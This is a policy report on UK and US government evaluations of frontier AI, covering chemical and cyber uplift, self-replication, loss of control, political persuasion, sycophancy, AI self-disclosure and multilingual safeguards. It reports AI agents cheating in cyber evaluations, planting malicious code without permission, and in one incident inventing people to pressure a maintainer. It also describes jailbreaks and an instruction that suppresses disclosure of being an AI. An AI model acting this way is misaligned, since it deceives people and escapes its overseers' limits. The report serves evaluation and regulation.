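The newest American test, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it with CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and published it in October 2026. The government chose the subject. Each of the 600 questions could come from an honest chemist or from someone planning harm. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even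 the questions they recognised as possibly dangerous.

Scale's research lead said the company also wanted to know how much a model would help a novice. The reported scores can't show that, because they measure the models' knowledge rather than what a person can do with a model's help.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies test people as well as models. In a UK AISI study, non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some using a frontier model and others using only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

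Odds are easy to misread. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with the model, not 94%. The practical meaning depends on how hard the task was to begin with:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with the model, at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |

These success rates are illustrative and don't come from the study. In the top row, the model would make success four times as likely, but most people would still fail.

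Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. The AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies, novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The advice may have helped, or the more diligent novices may have asked more questions.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the US government's first draft guidance on uplift studies, published on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced an earlier draft, which covered tests that a computer can run and score without human volunteers. Both drafts are voluntary.

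Common practices for uplift studies would help the EU, because the measured uplift depends on researchers' choices, such as who counts as a novice and how long the volunteers have. The comparison group matters most. If its members can use last year's models, the study measures how much danger the new model adds. If they have only a search engine, it measures the total danger from models, which will usually be larger. A regulator who compared two studies without checking their comparison groups could wrongly conclude that one model was much more dangerous than the other.

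### Cyber skills and simulated networks

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explained that UK AISI tests individual hacking skills with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level one until 2025. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 71% of the hardest tasks on average. Digital Today reported that it solved one in about ten minutes that would take a human expert about 12 hours.

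A real attacker must combine these skills, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. As of spring 2026, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates industrial control systems. This matters for the EU because the Code's definition of cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure.

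CAISI uses ExploitBench, the test that asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, and CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 difficult security puzzles. The British and American results for two leading models are similar where the tests are similar:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's hardest short tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| CAISI's CTF-Archive | 70.5% | 65.6% |
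| CAISI's ExploitBench | 40.7% | 57.2% |

Both governments found the two models about equally good at short challenges. But CAISI also found Mythos Preview much better at building working attacks, which matters more to a potential victim. A regulator who relied on one type of test could easily rank the models wrongly.

Scores also depend on how much computing power evaluators let a model use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the limit changed models' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. In July it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets around a task instead of solving it may seem better at hacking than it is, but the cheating is also useful evidence about whether people can control the model.

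### Autonomy and loss of control

UK AISI measures autonomy partly by the length of the tasks that a model can finish alone. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. A model would probably need to be able to complete long tasks alone to escape human control, but any good coding assistant needs this ability too.

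The AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests are closer to the EU's concern, because Recital 110 mentions models that copy themselves. The tests cover skills a model would need to spread across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing financial services' identity checks. The institute reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

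Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. A model would also have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would have about a 13% chance of completing all four. The tests use simplified tasks, so the real figure could be lower.

Loss of control also depends on a model's propensities, an area where the institute has become more active. In April 2026 it published methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported on simulations in which models could attack a software supply chain by planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

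The institute has also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It found no spontaneous cases in more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. However, the search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed sandbagging that the text didn't reveal.

UK AISI designed its July 2026 cyber exercise to compare two cyber ranges and measure hacking ability, but the agents also took 19 unauthorised actions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused.

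Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed.

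UK AISI's staff shut down every run within an hour of the first alert, so they could still stop the agents, but they had not reliably directed them for the previous three days. Under the Code's definition, the incident looks like an early warning of loss of control rather than an example of it.

American agencies have a term that fits the incident better. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. This definition covers much smaller events than the Code's, so it is more useful for spotting trouble early. But the document is voluntary advice for developers on handling incidents, not a test of models.

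CAISI has published little testing of this kind. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 tested whether outsiders could hijack the model through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents, but not whether the model would act against its operator.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyber capabilities. The table takes its main findings one at a time, as a regulator assessing cyber offence might.

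| Finding | What a regulator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2 | It was well behind the frontier but ahead of the previous best open-weight model | How it would do against people defending a network |
| It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts | It can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it initial access | Its true success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45% |
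| It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 | It is fairly good at exploiting flaws that evaluators point out | Whether it can find new flaws |
| It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20 | It lacked a dangerous skill that the best models had | Whether better tools or more computing power would change this |
| Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work | The developer's protections were weak for this kind of misuse | How it responds to openly malicious requests or questions about weapons |

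The single complete attack is more worrying than the average of 17 steps, because a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have about an 88% chance of at least one success. Early failures might alert defenders on a real network, but the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms.

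Small differences in the scores deserve less attention. In its own report earlier that month, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, three points lower than in the joint assessment.

The comparison with American models could also be misleading. Evaluators turned off the outer safeguards on the closed American models, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone planning an attack might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from helping, than from a more capable American model that refused.

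A regulator would learn almost nothing from this evaluation about the other three specified risks. The evaluators didn't ask Kimi K3 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or test whether it could manipulate people. The model worked through a long attack without help, an ability relevant to loss of control, but it was following the evaluators' instructions.

Even on cyber offence, UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 would be a weak basis for a decision under the Code, which suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Both bodies call their results preliminary and say the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. The model's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once Moonshot had published the weights.

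Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. After that, the finding about safeguards mattered less because users could remove them. By mid-September, GLM-5.3 had overtaken Kimi K3 in rank.

### Radiological and nuclear risks

Public evidence is missing for the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on chemistry and biology but no results on radiological or nuclear risks. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse, but none on radiological or nuclear misuse.

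Governments may still be testing for nuclear and radiological risks without publishing the results. The US Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, belongs to CAISI's taskforce and could test models in secret. Nuclear weapons also need closely guarded materials that a model's advice can't replace, which limits how much a model can add to the risk. This limit is weaker for radiological attacks because hospitals and factories use radioactive materials. A signatory may well conclude that its model adds little to either risk, but it can't cite a published British or American result to support that.

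### Accidents

The Code's CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks. Published tests mostly measure whether a model could help someone do something dangerous on purpose, and rarely whether it could lead a careful person to cause a disaster by accident.

A model could give a legitimate laboratory a protocol that works but leaves out a containment step. UK AISI's rubric measures feasibility, so this protocol could score well. A European evaluator could use the same tasks and have biosafety specialists mark the answers for safety too. As more scientists rely on models, these safety checks may become as important as testing for misuse.

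American officials consider accidents mainly after they happen. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The resulting report covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The agency plans to update its incident response guidance, which would help a company limit the damage from an accident but wouldn't help a regulator judge before release how likely one was.

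### Testing the mitigations

The Code requires a provider's safeguards to withstand people trying to defeat them. British and American test results are very useful for judging whether they do, although they don't cover every kind of mitigation.

By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get one model to answer dangerous biological questions, but more than seven hours with another model released six months later. AISI found that developers' investment in safeguards explained such differences in effort much better than the models' general ability did. Defences were usually weaker outside biology, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a model well protected against biological misuse is also well protected against hacking.

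The wording of a test request can matter as much as its subject. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building real exploits without any stated bad intention. A provider that tested only openly malicious requests could miss this gap and report excellent safeguards.

For open-weight models, developers can try removing dangerous material from the training data so that attackers have less to unlock. UK AISI tested this on protein models in October 2026. The removal worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo it.

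The Code also requires providers to protect a model's weights from theft, but the published British and American evaluations don't test that. UK AISI does study safeguards against loss of control. In 2026 it began attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models, and has published early lessons from that work.

### From a capability to an acceptable risk

UK AISI and CAISI measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A provider that follows the Code also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

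Two regulators could accept every result in the Kimi K3 assessment and still disagree about the model. One might approve it because it was far behind the frontier and never achieved the most serious kind of exploit. The other might object because the model can take over a weakly defended network and its weights can't be recalled once downloaded. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how many European organisations have networks like the simulated one, how many criminals would use the model, and what those criminals could already do with GLM-5.2.

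Risk tiers help only if providers define them precisely. Suppose a provider promises not to release a model that "can take over a small company network without help". Kimi K3 did this on a test network in one of ten attempts. Whether it has reached the tier depends on the required success rate, which the provider never specified, and on whether the test network is enough like a real company's. The AI Office could ask providers to state both requirements before testing begins, so that they can't choose a convenient interpretation after seeing the results.

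## What has been measured about manipulation and democratic processes

American and British officials usually leave out harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, when they list the dangers they test frontier models for. The Code puts most emphasis on exchanges with many turns and on influence that people can't reasonably detect.

No published test covers the Code's whole definition of harmful manipulation, but UK AISI has run some of the largest studies of parts of it, including how far chatbots change political opinions, what voters learn from chatbots, and how people become attached to them.

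### What makes a chatbot persuasive

UK AISI's main persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It comprised three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

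The researchers compared final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation moved opinion by about 9 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive:

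| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (two open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

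The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which draft reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among drafts. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, so that it matched or beat the older GPT-4o. The technique helped commercial models much less.

This result suggests a weakness in the AI Act's computing-power threshold. By the researchers' figures, training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the threshold. A campaign could therefore use a highly persuasive model whose developer never had to assess manipulation.

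No personalisation method added more than one point, which is surprisingly little given that the Code mentions personalised targeting. But the models had only people's stated views and some basic demographic and political details. A company with years of someone's messages might achieve a larger effect.

### The cost in accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share fell when models were pushed hardest to persuade. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

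Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

These models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from lying. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. Listeners still hear the false claims, whatever the cause. AISI added in December 2025 that there was little evidence of such systems being used for large-scale malicious persuasion.

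### Contests with human persuaders

A model that moves opinion by 9 points is more worrying if a skilled person can't do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points.

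The researchers then gave the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Practicing with it reduced the AI's advantage but did not eliminate it. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and keep its messages to about 50 words. A messaging platform could impose similar limits, but a campaign that runs its own chatbot has no reason to do so.

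AI also led people to donate more money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

People were poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

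In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the people who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin and others that tested how conversations with AI affected voters' preferences in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, an EU member state.

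### From a change of opinion to votes

A shift of 12.9 points doesn't mean that 12.9% of people would vote differently. A simple calculation shows how much depends on other assumptions. Suppose that:

- 10 million people vote in an election between two candidates.
- One campaign persuades some of them to have a full conversation with its chatbot, and its rival does nothing similar.
- The chatbot changes support for a candidate as much as the experiments changed opinions on policy.
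- For every point of average change, one in a hundred of the people reached switches candidate.

The last assumption tends to overstate how many people switch votes, because someone can move from 20 to 33 on a scale of support and still vote the same way. Each person who switches changes the margin by two votes, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The change in the margin is therefore 2 × people reached × change in points ÷ 100.

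| Voters reached | Effect immediately after the conversation (12.9 points) | Effect months later (1.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | 25,800 votes, or 0.26% of the total | 3,800 votes, or 0.04% |
| 1 million (10%) | 258,000 votes, or 2.6% | 38,000 votes, or 0.38% |

A change of 2.6% would decide many close elections, but a million voters would have to talk to the chatbot shortly before polling day. At 14 minutes each, the typical length in the 2026 experiments, they would spend more than 230,000 hours in conversation. The researchers paid their participants, whereas a campaign would have to find people willing to do it unpaid. If only one person in a thousand switched for each point of change, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large.

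Repeated conversations could have a larger effect, and a rival's chatbot could cancel the effect out. The estimate of the effect months later is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the 0.38% in the table could be as low as 0.08% or as high as 0.66%.

To judge whether a chatbot harmed an election, a regulator needs to know whether its claims were true, whether people knew who was behind them, and whether anyone lost the chance to vote. Even a reliable estimate of how many votes it changed wouldn't measure that harm. Campaigns try to change votes, and one that does so with accurate arguments and an openly labelled chatbot hasn't distorted anything. A chatbot could also damage an election without changing anyone's opinion, for example by giving one party's supporters the wrong polling date.

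### Voters who ask chatbots for information

Many voters use chatbots for political information without any campaign being involved. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to research current affairs or political issues. The result clearly depends on how the question is worded, because when respondents were asked for their sources of political information, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television.

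According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), surveys suggest that only a small proportion of American voters knowingly use chatbots for information about politics and elections, although about a quarter of adults use chatbots every day. Social media platforms also use language models to check facts and moderate posts, so AI can affect what voters see even if they never open a chatbot.

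UK AISI's researchers then tested what people learn by asking 1,147 people to research two of four political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner.

The result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that chatbots and search engines are equally good. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 points. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat only differences below 0.05 as negligible, and their data can't rule out larger ones.

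In another experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed the results. This result seems to contradict the persuasion studies, but the experiment mainly measured belief in factual statements, not support for policies. The persuasive chatbot also argued for a randomly chosen side, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

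AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concluded that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It acknowledged that the research covered one country, one election, a handful of models and short sessions.

An American assessment was much more critical. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reported that Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots. They found a material flaw in about 90% of answers about the 2026 midterm elections. The writer is one of Forum AI's experts, so this isn't an independent account.

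The British and American findings can both be right. Forum AI counted factual errors, partisan lean and links to foreign state-controlled media as flaws. An answer with one bad source could fail Forum AI's test and still leave a voter better informed. Questions about a current campaign are also harder than questions about long-running issues such as climate change. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers say it is too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy.

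### Flattery and attachment

A chatbot can also distort people's beliefs through sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) studied what provokes it. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then reworded them as statements, beliefs and strong convictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to these, and other models graded the answers.

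AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* found almost no sycophancy when users asked questions. Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher when the input wasn't a question, and models agreed most with users who sounded most certain. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic.

If politics follows the same pattern, someone who writes "I'm convinced the vote was rigged" will get more agreement than someone who asks whether it was. The study didn't test this. It used single messages written for the experiment, on subjects without a clear factual answer.

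Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right. People also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains models on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally make the models more sycophantic.

UK AISI has studied emotional attachment over a longer period. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal workings. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

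At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and relied on the model slightly more. After a month, the researchers found no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm.

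In the same study, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The AI Security Institute also found that during a June 2025 outage of Character.AI, a companion service, posts on an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times their usual rate. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, though people who post during an outage are probably more attached than most users. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that companions can comfort people in the short term but draw them away from human relationships.

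These findings are relevant to the Code's concern with public mental health. They would also be evidence of harmful manipulation if attached users were easier to persuade, but attachment alone doesn't show that.

### Whether models admit to being AI

People can't allow for a chatbot's motives if they think they are talking to a human. *RealityTest*, by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, tests whether models identify themselves as AI when asked. It uses 3,152 questions that 784 people in 49 countries typed or spoke in one of five languages, whereas earlier tests mostly used questions written by researchers or machines.

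Only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked whether their partner was married or could join a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether they would get one. People were especially reluctant to ask directly in dating scenarios, presumably because a real match might take offence.

AISI's *RealityTest* reports results for 17 text models and six speech models. When asked directly whether they were AI, the text models said so between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

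The single instruction "Never say you are AI" reduced every model's rate of disclosing that it was an AI to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate fell from almost 90% to under 5%. Whoever sets up a chatbot, whether a company or a criminal, writes such instructions, so a model's good score under normal conditions doesn't show how it would behave in a covert campaign.

Disclosing that a message is AI-generated may also protect people less than regulators hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. People still have good reason to want the label, because it lets them decide whether to continue the conversation.

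### How the evidence fits the Code's definition

The studies cover some parts of the Code's definition much better than others.

| Part of the definition | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | Accuracy of models' claims when they try to persuade | Misleading people with facts that are true but selective |
| Large populations | Experiments with tens of thousands of British adults | Effects on people who didn't volunteer for a study |
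| High-stakes decision-makers | None of these experiments | Whether a model could sway a minister, judge or general |
| Many-turn exchanges | Political conversations of up to ten turns, and a month of companionship | Political persuasion over weeks or months |
| Influence people can't detect | Failure to notice false claims, and models' disclosure rates | How much hiding the AI's identity or purpose adds to its influence |

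People will probably disagree most about what counts as distortion. A provider could argue that a model informs voters by giving them 25 relevant facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that accurate AI persuasion could have this effect. But a model can also mislead people by giving 25 true facts in favour of a policy and none against it, which fact-checking each claim separately would not detect.

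The lack of evidence on decision-makers is just as serious, because someone who wants to change a country's policy may need to persuade only one official. Officials may be harder to influence because they have advisers and expert knowledge. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This is weak evidence about officials, because knowing a lot about a subject is very different from being responsible for a decision.

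In March 2026 the Commission's Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code, discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and forecast when models might reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A scenario sets out who might cause a harm and how, so that a provider can work out what to test.

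For example, a foreign government might use a model to run thousands of fake accounts that spend the two months before an election befriending undecided voters. The model's provider could use RealityTest to see whether the accounts would admit to being AI, and a persuasion experiment to estimate the effect of each conversation. It would still need to estimate how many voters would reply and how quickly the platform would remove the accounts.

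A scenario about a minister's adviser would need different tests, because an average result across thousands of ordinary voters would be little help. The provider might give the model a hidden goal in a long policy discussion, then check whether experienced officials notice the bias or change their recommendation.

### Research and routine testing

Britain researches persuasion in depth, but there is no public sign that it routinely tests each new model for it before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute says it "tests" cyber and autonomy skills but "researches" societal risks.

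The institute continued this research after changing its name, but the results lag behind new releases. The experiments behind the *Science* paper ended in May 2025, seven months before publication. The 2026 study included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. By September 2026 the institute was reporting on GPT-6 Astra but had published no figure for that model's persuasiveness. CAISI's tests for Communist Party narratives don't provide one either.

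Routine testing looks feasible. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for people's starting views, researchers would need about 1,570 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between a new model and its predecessor. Hackenburg and colleagues held a persuasion tournament with 9,475 conversations in three weeks, so an evaluator could probably compare two models within the Code's usual 20 business days.

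Evaluators could run a quicker automated check before testing a new model with people. In a few hours, they could have the model argue with simulated voters, count its claims and check their accuracy. Claims are worth counting because, in the 2026 study, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A model that persuades in another way, such as through friendship, might pass this check, so it couldn't replace tests with people. Evaluators could also run RealityTest on every new model, because UK AISI has released the full benchmark.

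Developers that have signed the Code have a stronger reason than UK AISI to make such tests routine. Their safety policies have diverged. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would deal with the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. As a signatory of the Code, it must still assess the risk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Google reported that November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level of concern the company had set.

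OpenAI staff also worked with MIT on a one-off study, a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people to examine how chatbots affect mental wellbeing (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). A month-long trial would be hard to repeat before every release, but a developer could run one after release and use the results to improve its next model.

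## Whether test results in English hold in other European languages

The EU has 24 official languages, but most published government results for frontier models come from tests in English. UK AISI ran its large persuasion experiments on British adults. Public tests for weapons and cyber risks are "especially concentrated in English", according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers.

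A model may perform worse in other languages than in English, for example by giving less accurate answers in Maltese. Its safeguards may also fail, so that it gives dangerous help in Latvian that it would refuse in English. Poor performance mainly harms the person using the model, but a failed safeguard can harm anyone, whatever language they speak.

### The legal status of language testing

The Code's Safety and Security chapter doesn't require a provider to test its model in more than one language. Article 55 of the Act, which the chapter puts into practice, doesn't mention languages either. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are unlikely to contain a rule on systemic-risk tests, since they cover duties under Article 53, according to the European Commission.

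The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider that sells a model to Polish companies but tests it only in English could have trouble defending its results, because the AI Office could ask why they should apply to use in Polish.

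Other parts of the chapter also support testing in several languages:

- Evaluators must match the model's expected context of use. The chapter's examples are software tools, not languages, but a customer's language is plainly part of the context.
- The people likely to misuse a model, whose skill evaluators must match, may not work in English.
- The more a provider relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard.
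- Non-discrimination is among the chapter's examples of risks, and unreliable performance is among the possible sources. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names language as a prohibited ground of discrimination.

Non-discrimination would justify testing whether a model serves Maltese speakers worse, but only if the provider identifies that as a systemic risk. The legal case for testing safeguards in several languages is much stronger, because signatories must always assess the four specified risks.

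Signatories must also update their report on a model if developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations. A convincing study showing that the model's refusals fail in Slovak might trigger this duty, even though no rule had required the provider to test in Slovak.

### The international joint tests

Government institutes from several countries test models together through an international network. The Code refers to this network by an earlier name and requires signatories to consider its findings if the AI Office endorses the network for that purpose.

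NIST reported that the network's pilot exercise used a benchmark covering 14 languages, but that benchmark measured the model's capabilities, not its safety. In a later exercise led by Singapore, the institutes tested safeguards by giving two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

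The exercise covered ten languages, of which only English and French are official in the EU. The other eight were Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes chose languages that their own staff could speak.

On average, human reviewers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions, especially outside English. English was not the safest language on privacy, where it scored about 8% below the best of the other languages for one model and about 14% below for the other.

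In French, both models gave acceptable answers more than 90% of the time on two of the three sets of prompts. On the third, which was meant to override their instructions, the rate ranged from 20% to above 90%, depending on the type of attack.

These results are a poor guide to Latvian or Maltese, because developers have far more French text to train on. French accounts for 4.3% of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a large web archive that developers use for training. The exercise also tested only two models, mostly with a single run in each language.

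Its findings about automated grading are more widely useful. An AI model graded the answers before people did, and the human reviewers disagreed with 18.9% of its grades in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The model often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. An automated test in Estonian could have the same flaw, and the evaluators wouldn't know unless Estonian speakers checked the grades.

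The European Commission and France also took part in a joint exercise on AI agents, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

### Refusals in twelve EU languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether models refused harmful requests in 12 official EU languages, using 1,400 requests in each and other AI models to judge the answers. The table shows how often two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, gave a harmful answer.

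| Language | Llama 3.1 8B (smaller) | Llama 3.1 70B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 3.3% |
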